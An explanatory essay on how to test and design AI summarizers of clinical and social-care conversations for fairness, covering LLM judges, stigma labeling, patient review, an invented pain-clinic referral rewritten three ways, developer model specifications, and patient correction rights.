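Physicians needed about ten minutes to rate each summary on the new scale. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, gave the same task to OpenAI's o3-mini, which took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. On 40 test summaries, its agreement with seven physicians was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers left the stigma item out of their item-by-item comparison because raters had answered it yes or no instead of on a five-point scale. The high overall agreement therefore doesn't show that the model can recognize stigmatizing language.

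An LLM judge that agrees with human raters on one quality often disagrees with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes research in which the best of five LLM judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling several judges helped little. The paper recommends validating a judge separately on each criterion.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) notes that LLM judges can also prefer longer answers, answers in a certain position or their own output. Croxford and colleagues found no sign that judges' agreement with physicians depended on which model had written the summary. But a judge that doesn't favor its own summaries can still share their slant. If a summarizer and a judge both learned from case files that rarely explain missed payments, the summarizer may leave out the tenant's broken boiler, and the judge may find nothing important missing.

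Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20 percent of slanted omissions independently, only 4 percent will get past both, but nearly 20 percent may if the judges share the habit that causes the misses. Even judges from different companies may share it. A hospital could test a judge by planting slants in fair summaries, for example by deleting a reason or changing "says" to "claims", and counting how many the judge catches.

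Models are also poor at predicting how well people think a summary represents them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated a summary of other people's opinions, including how well it represented their own. The correlation between their ratings and those of general-purpose LLMs never exceeded 0.4. A judge model that the researchers trained to predict these ratings did better, but it was weakest on representation. Its rankings of five summarizing models correlated with people's rankings at 0.6 for representation and 0.9 for neutrality.

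### Agreement among professionals

Each detector reproduces particular people's idea of stigma. A clinician and two research assistants labeled the sentences that Chen and colleagues used. Members of the research team labeled the notes for Xavier and colleagues, and a third member settled disagreements. Walker and colleagues relied on a physician's assistant and a behavioral data scientist. Sethi and colleagues combined a term list inspired by the National Institute on Drug Abuse with fixed rules and the judgment of one addiction specialist. No patients took part in the labeling that these papers describe.

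The labelers often agreed with one another, and in the data that Chen and colleagues used, Cohen's kappa was above 0.9, which is very high. But this shows only that they applied the same definition consistently, and another team may use a different one. Sethi and colleagues did not count a note that a patient felt "stinking drunk", because the quotation marks attributed the words to him. The definition used by Xavier and colleagues treats quotation marks as a possible sign of disbelief. The two teams could therefore label the same sentence differently even if the members of each team agreed perfectly with one another, and neither team would know whether the patient minded seeing the sentence in his record.

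Professionals often judge a summary's fairness on patients' behalf. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated the tone of 90 percent of 494 AI notes as appropriate. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* had clinicians judge whether the language was acceptable to share with a patient. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians looked for bias in notes from an AI scribe they had used themselves. Clinicians know which wording would mislead a colleague, but a doctor who has written "poor historian" for 20 years may no longer notice how it sounds to a patient.

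Chen and colleagues cite a large survey in which 10 percent of patients had felt judged or offended by something in their records. American patients can now read most of their notes online for free, so asking them about a summary no longer requires special access.

### Asking the person described

Few researchers have asked people to judge AI summaries of their own words. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) identify the lack of patients' and caregivers' perspectives as the gap mentioned most often in studies of AI scribes. Most studies rely on what clinicians think patients experienced.

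Research on AI interviewers comes closer to testing fairness. The user study in *SparkMe* (2026) includes a five-point accuracy rating for the interviewer's summaries and interpretations, from frequent major inaccuracies to none. Someone could give the top rating and still dislike how the summary portrayed her. In *Modular Conversational Agents for Surveys and Interviews* (2024), an AI interviewer paraphrased people's answers back to them, and several said this helped them answer more precisely. But the researchers, not the participants, checked whether the final summaries reflected the participants' opinions.

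Some researchers have a model stand in for the participant. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tells an LLM to read an interview "from the participant's perspective" and estimate how comfortable the person was. The team had three people with experience in qualitative research validate its LLM judges. This can show that the model reads a transcript as a trained outsider would, but a participant may have been uncomfortable without saying so.

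Qualitative researchers have an older method called member checking, in which they show their findings to the people they studied. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), twelve interviewees read a 15-page report and discussed each finding. The researchers asked whether it matched their experience, whether anything seemed inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything relevant was missing. The last question matters most for summaries, because a reader who checks only the text provided can easily overlook omissions.

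The interviewees suggested no changes to the interpretations. The report may have been right, but people can also agree out of politeness or because they don't want to argue with someone who has power over them. For example, a patient who needs another prescription has a strong reason to approve her doctor's note.

The person described can also be wrong about whether a summary is fair. She may forget what she said, or want the summary to leave out something true that hurts her case. A parent under investigation, for example, may object to an accurate account of a child's injuries. Her objection counts as evidence, but reviewers should check it against the transcript. She does usually know better than any other reviewer what she meant and which of her reasons mattered to her.

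### A test that a hospital or council could run

The following sequence is a synthesis of these studies, not an established standard. The early steps take less effort and catch errors that the person described should not have to find herself.

1. Take a random sample of conversations, with permission, and add extra cases from groups at greater risk, such as people who used an interpreter. Compare some transcripts with the recordings. If speech recognition is worse for one group, the vendor should fix that first. The sample size limits what a clean result can justify. If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 random summaries, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and with 300 summaries about 1 percent.

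2. Have a reviewer list the main facts, reasons and requests in each transcript before seeing the summary, then compare the two in both directions. An unsupported statement justifies correcting that record, and repeated serious ones justify suspending the tool. If reasons often go missing, the template or prompt needs changing. A good result justifies saying that the summaries are accurate and complete by the reviewer's standard.

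3. Run a word list or classifier, read every flagged sentence in context, and read a random sample of the others to estimate what it missed. Confirmed problems justify changing the prompt or the wording. A low count doesn't justify calling the summaries fair.

4. Run a counterfactual audit with repeated summaries of each version. A consistent difference that affects what readers learn about someone's needs justifies rejecting or changing the model, even if the average gap is small. If the audit finds no difference, the hospital can say so only for the attributes it tested and for gaps large enough to detect.

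5. Ask staff to rate the AI summaries alongside human ones of the same conversations, without telling them which are which. If the AI versions do at least as well, the hospital can say that they meet the staff's needs. An LLM judge can extend this to more summaries if it has caught most of the planted slants.

6. Show people the summaries of their own conversations. Someone who has no say over their care or benefits should ask what is wrong, what is overstated, what is missing and which words they would reject. They should also be free to decline, since a summary may describe abuse or a death. If several people name a missing point that no reviewer had listed in step 2, the reviewers were using the wrong standard and should repeat that step with the new points. If most people accept their summaries and the objections don't cluster in one group, the hospital can say that those who answered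 generally found them fair. It should also report how many people didn't answer, because those who distrust the hospital most may be among them.

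## What should a summarizer preserve, and who should decide?

A person may accept every fact in a summary of her own words and still object to how it describes her. The summarizer's designer has to anticipate such objections when writing its prompt and template, and a rule that prevents one objection often causes another.

### One referral, three policies

In this invented example, a hospital doctor refers a patient to a pain clinic:

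> Thank you for seeing Ms K, 46, who is back yet again demanding stronger painkillers. She claims her back pain "never stops". She takes naproxen. She got hostile when I explained that we don't hand out opioids, and informed me that I was "the third doctor to treat me like an addict". She refused to let me examine her, then walked out before the physiotherapist arrived because she apparently had to get home to her mother. No red flags. I would be grateful for your assessment and advice.

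"Red flags" are signs of a dangerous cause, such as an infection or a tumor. The clinic uses an LLM to shorten referrals for its specialists. If the designer tells the model to keep the author's wording, it might write:

> Ms K, 46, is back again demanding stronger painkillers than naproxen. Claims back pain "never stops". Hostile when refused opioids. Refused examination and walked out before physiotherapy. No red flags.

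If the designer asks for neutral wording:

> Ms K, 46, has constant back pain and requests stronger pain relief than naproxen. Opioids were not prescribed, and she was not examined. She left before physiotherapy because of caring responsibilities. There were no red flags.

And if the designer tells the model to report opinions as the views of whoever holds them:

> Ms K, 46, reports back pain that "never stops" on naproxen and asked for stronger painkillers. The referring doctor refused opioids and describes her as hostile. She said he was "the third doctor to treat me like an addict". He reports that she refused examination and left early, apparently to get home to her mother. He noted no red flags, but had not examined her.

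| What the specialist learns | Author's wording | Neutral wording | Attributed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pain | A doubtful claim | A fact | Her report |
| The argument | She was hostile | Nothing | His view of her and her complaint about him |
| Why she left | Nothing | A guess about her family | The doctor's version of her reason |
| The missing examination | She refused it | It didn't happen | He says she refused, so "no red flags" means less |

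It is reasonable to keep the author's wording. The doctor signed the note, and a summarizer that edits his opinion misrepresents him. The clinic's staff may also want to know that the last appointment ended in an argument. But this summary repeats his irritation and leaves out the remark that explains hers. In the experiments with stigmatizing notes, both trainee doctors and LLMs chose less intensive treatment after reading similar wording.

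The neutral version would probably get Ms K a fairer hearing at the clinic, and Beach and colleagues want AI note-writing tools to avoid such terms. But neutral wording also removes both her complaint that three doctors have treated her like an addict and the language that supports it. If she later complained to the hospital, an investigator who had only the summary would see an ordinary decision not to prescribe opioids. If a hospital tracked bias by searching its records for stigmatizing words, its figures would improve as soon as it installed the software, whatever its doctors were writing. Models are also not very good at neutralizing, since rewriting hostile notes did little to make their treatment decisions fairer.

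The attributed version keeps the evidence but is about twice as long as the others. The specialist also still learns that a colleague found Ms K hostile, and many readers will believe the colleague.

A designer can treat loaded words differently. "Yet again" and "claims" show only that the doctor was annoyed, so a summarizer can drop them. "Hostile" refers to something that happened, but the doctor doesn't say what the patient did, so a summary that uses the word should attribute it to him. Her complaint should stay in any version, because it shows the specialist how she expects doctors to treat her.

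### Quoting people and vouching for them

Asking a model to preserve someone's voice only partly works, so quoting them is the surest way to keep their wording. Ursin and Salloch connect the patient's own account with narrative medicine, a movement which holds that doctors give better care when they can absorb and reflect on patients' stories. They accept that such an account is organized differently from a medical note, so a specialist with ten minutes may prefer a paraphrase under the usual headings. Some readers also take a quoted word or two as mockery.

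A misattributed quotation also does more damage than a misattributed paraphrase. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analyzed 484 comments from online forums for clinicians. One commenter reported that an AI scribe had recorded the doctor as giving a percentage chance of a cure, when the patient had been speculating. Another had seen a couple together, and the scribe recorded the husband's intestinal bleeding as the wife's, along with her own bone or joint problem. These anonymous anecdotes don't show how often scribes confuse speakers, but both errors produced notes that a stranger would find plausible.

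Quotation is most useful when the exact words may matter later, such as when a patient refuses a treatment or accuses someone. Paraphrasing a patient's symptoms usually loses little.

Dropping "she reports", as Lee and colleagues suggest, removes a hint of doubt but also hides whether anyone checked the statement. A summarizer could decide whether to attribute a statement by considering who was in a position to know. Ms K knows better than anyone whether her back hurts all the time, so a summarizer can reasonably state her constant pain as fact. A clinician's unchecked statement needs attribution as much as a patient's does. The referring doctor hadn't examined Ms K, so he was not in a good position to know whether she had red flags, yet two of the three summaries assert that she had none.

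This rule would not suit every setting. In a claim for disability benefits, the officer may have to decide whether the pain is as bad as the claimant describes. Stating the claimant's description as fact would prejudge that question, so there the summarizer should attribute what both sides say.

### Feelings and circumstances

Suppose the model had replaced Ms K's remark with "she expressed frustration with her care". The summary would still contain an emotion, and it might seem kinder than quoting her. But it would leave out her accusation that three doctors had treated her in a particular way, which the hospital could investigate. Softening an angry remark can turn a complaint about other people into a description of the speaker's mood.

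Some people want summaries to keep much more feeling. Meers and colleagues surveyed carers in England about AI note-taking in social care. Many of those who opposed it thought the software would miss tone of voice, body language and distress. One asked what would happen if a confused person gave an answer and then changed their mind.

The main argument for leaving feelings out is privacy. The survey described a man or woman called Alex who becomes tearful while a social worker assesses a mobility problem. A record of those tears might help the next social worker to be gentle, but Alex may not want every official who opens the file to read about them. The survey's measures of fairness contain the same conflict. Respondents judged whether the process was designed to understand Alex's situation fully and whether it collected only the minimum necessary personal information, and no summarizer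 can maximize both.

Circumstances are easier to judge than feelings because they often explain a decision that someone might otherwise hold against the person. Ms K left because of her mother, just as part of the tenant's rent was missing because of the broken boiler. If a summarizer keeps an event that needs explaining, it should normally keep the reason too. Omitting tears that explain nothing in the record is more reasonable, and Alex could be asked about them.

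### Writing for the professional or the person described

Patients in the United States can now read most of their medical notes, and Atiku and Olakotan describe the result as a "dual-audience" problem. A note has to help a clinician's colleagues make decisions, but it also has to be clear to the patient and not insult her. According to one commenter, patients take offense at the word "obesity" and at stock phrases such as "patient denies" and "patient complains".

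Some clinicians fear that they will have to stop being frank, and one predicted "utter chaos" if emergency patients could read their notes. Another thought that sharing notes might improve care a little, because the clinician could no longer speculate about a patient's weight "behind their back" and had to raise it in the examination room. This suggests that writing for patients can change what doctors say to them as well as what they write.

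Ursin and Salloch point out that a note written for a patient to follow easily may lose medical precision, while a precise one may be too hard for her to understand. She has a practical reason to want a note she can follow, since by the estimate Ursin and Salloch cite, patients immediately forget up to 80 percent of what clinicians tell them.

An LLM can easily write a separate version for each reader, but the versions may differ in their judgments as well as their vocabulary. Ms K might receive a letter that thanks her for discussing pain relief, while the clinic receives one that calls her hostile. She could not object to a description she had never seen. Two versions are fair only if they contain the same claims about her and she can read both.

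### What developers tell their models

Companies that train LLMs also make some of these choices, because a model follows its default behavior when a hospital's prompt doesn't address a question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. One of its examples is similar to the rewriting experiments. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so a model that edits the content has interpreted the request too liberally.

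That rule protects a writer who asks for help with her own text, but a summary usually describes someone other than the person who asked for it. Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions the model should give weight to, from other people, whose interests it should still consider. If Claude translates a conversation, the person who wants the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not. By the same reasoning, the pain clinic and its specialist would be principals, and Ms K would not. The model should be honest and considerate toward her, but it wouldn't take instructions from her about how to describe her.

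Businesses that build products on Claude can also restrict what it does. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there could plausibly be a legitimate business reason for it, but it should give less benefit of the doubt when the instruction could do more harm. A clinic could probably tell Claude to leave family circumstances out of referral summaries, since saving specialists' time is a legitimate reason. Whether Claude should object would depend on how likely it thought the omission was to hurt patients.

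OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for its models, lets a model transform text that a user has supplied, explicitly including by summarizing or paraphrasing it, even if the text contains material the model would not otherwise produce. The model should use only what is in the text and add no new prohibited content. This safety exception covers whether a model may summarize a violent or sensitive document, but not how fairly the summary should treat the person speaking in it.

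Other rules in the October 2025 version bear on fairness more directly:

- The model must not steer users toward an agenda of its own, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints".
- On sensitive or controversial topics that call for objectivity, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source.
- It should apply the same standards to similar cases. In the example, "Mike" and "Maria" submit the same mathematical proof and should get the same score.

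The rule about subjective terms would allow the attributed summary of Ms K's referral and probably rule out the one that repeats "hostile" as fact. The example of the two students resembles a counterfactual audit. The rule against steering is less helpful than it sounds, because a model with no agenda can still produce a slanted summary. It may have followed a clinic's template or a habit from its training text. OpenAI also tells models to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and supporting evidence. This suits explaining a scientific dispute, but it resembles the proportional rule for summarizing consultations and could leave out an unusual experience that only one person reports.

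OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do. Written rules also describe how developers intend a model to behave, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. A hospital therefore still has to test the summaries it gets.

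### What patients and carers want

In April 2026, YouGov polled 4,039 adults about AI scribes for Healthwatch England. Eighty-one percent wanted health professionals to tell them about the scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11 percent didn't want to give consent at every appointment but wanted the option to opt out. Sixty-nine percent would be more comfortable if the professional clearly committed to checking the draft.

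Respondents were almost evenly divided on the government's plan to introduce scribes across the health service, with 38 percent in favor and 37 percent against. But more were strongly opposed (21 percent) than strongly in favor (11 percent). Disabled people were more skeptical than others, which matters because they are likely to have more notes written about them.

Staff in the English health service don't need opt-in consent to use an AI scribe for a patient's direct care, although official guidance tells them to mention it at the start. Some patients found out only afterward. Consent affects what there is to summarize, since one of these patients told Healthwatch England that they would not have shared some details with the doctor if the scribe's presence had been clear.

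Meers and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,127 carers and analyzed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. About half looked after someone who had been through a social care assessment. All read about Alex's assessment, but the researchers randomly varied how the social worker took notes. In one version, she typed them herself. In another, AI wrote a summary, which she checked and corrected. In the third, she used the AI summary without checking it. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

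| The process... | Human notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed Alex to express themselves | 72.7 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Treated Alex as more than a case to process | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex sufficient control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

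Checking made a large difference to nearly every answer. Carers thought a checked AI summary was about as good a basis for a decision as human notes, but they still thought it treated Alex less like a person. Ratings for control were low even for human notes, and some participants suggested in their comments that the person assessed should get a copy of the summary and be able to correct it.

The carers were not a representative sample, and they judged a description of a process without seeing any notes. In that description, the social worker corrected errors where necessary, but not all real social workers check so carefully. A council that cites these results to justify using AI with human review should make sure the review happens.

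### Keeping the speaker's account

Ursin and Salloch make four recommendations to developers. An AI scribe should support a doctor's reasoning, for example by asking her to confirm or refine the main conclusions instead of filling them in itself. It should leave her in control of how the note represents the visit, and it should protect patients' authentic narratives. It should also suit the setting, such as by providing stricter privacy in psychiatry and less detailed notes when a doctor has to break bad news.

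To protect narratives, they propose keeping the patient's words only with informed consent and only for a limited "contestability window", during which people could use the record to check the note or refresh their memory. The system would then delete the record by default. They also want patients and doctors to be able to pause recording where reasonable.

The time limit is a compromise, since permanent transcripts would increase the risk of hacking and lawsuits. Private vendors could also store huge numbers of intimate conversations and use them to train models or develop products, so Ursin and Salloch want explicit limits on secondary uses. Their other proposals have drawbacks too. Doctors constantly asked for confirmation may start to approve the requests without reading them, and hospital systems with standard licenses may not allow different settings for each visit.

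Liability can be a reason to keep a transcript as well as to delete it. A transcript may embarrass some doctors, but it could clear the doctor whose scribe recorded a patient's guess about a cure as the doctor's own. It may also be the patient's only way to prove what she said. The retention window should therefore start when she can read the note. If it started at the visit, it could end before she knew of any problem.

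While the transcript exists, software could link each sentence of the summary to the passage behind it. A doctor could then check in seconds who said something, and a patient could show where a paraphrase went wrong. The software could also highlight passages that no sentence of the summary draws on, since links alone would not reveal omissions. Before the transcript is deleted, the patient could choose a few of the most important passages to keep permanently.

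A separate field for the speaker's own account would let them add information missing from the text being summarized. Ms K could have added to the referral: "I didn't refuse. I asked if a woman could examine me." None of the three summaries could contain this, because the doctor never wrote it down. One clinician quoted by Atiku and Olakotan proposed a similar division for doctors, with AI text to satisfy the billing department and a free-text section for colleagues. But readers may treat the patient's field as opinion and everything else as fact, or skip the field when they are busy. People who find writing difficult would also need someone to take down their words.

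### Correcting the record

Atiku and Olakotan cite research that found patients often spot serious mistakes in their notes but have no practical way to get them corrected. They argue that letting patients read their notes changes little unless patients can also challenge them, and they want enforceable ways to trace where text came from and to contest errors. Healthwatch England asks regulators to set out how staff must check AI summaries and which body patients can turn to when something goes wrong.

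UK data protection law already lets people see the personal data that an organization holds about them, have inaccurate data corrected and have incomplete data completed. In the United States, the federal HIPAA privacy rule lets patients see their health records and request amendments. A provider can refuse an amendment if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, but the provider may pass on an accurate summary of it instead of the full text.

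These rights work best for errors that someone can prove, such as a wrong drug. Ms K would struggle to show that "hostile" is inaccurate, because it is the doctor's opinion. She would have a better chance of adding what she said about the examination, which would let the specialist compare the two accounts. The correction would also have to reach the pain clinic. If the hospital amends its referral after the clinic has summarized it, the specialist may keep reading the old summary unless the software updates it or marks it as out of date.
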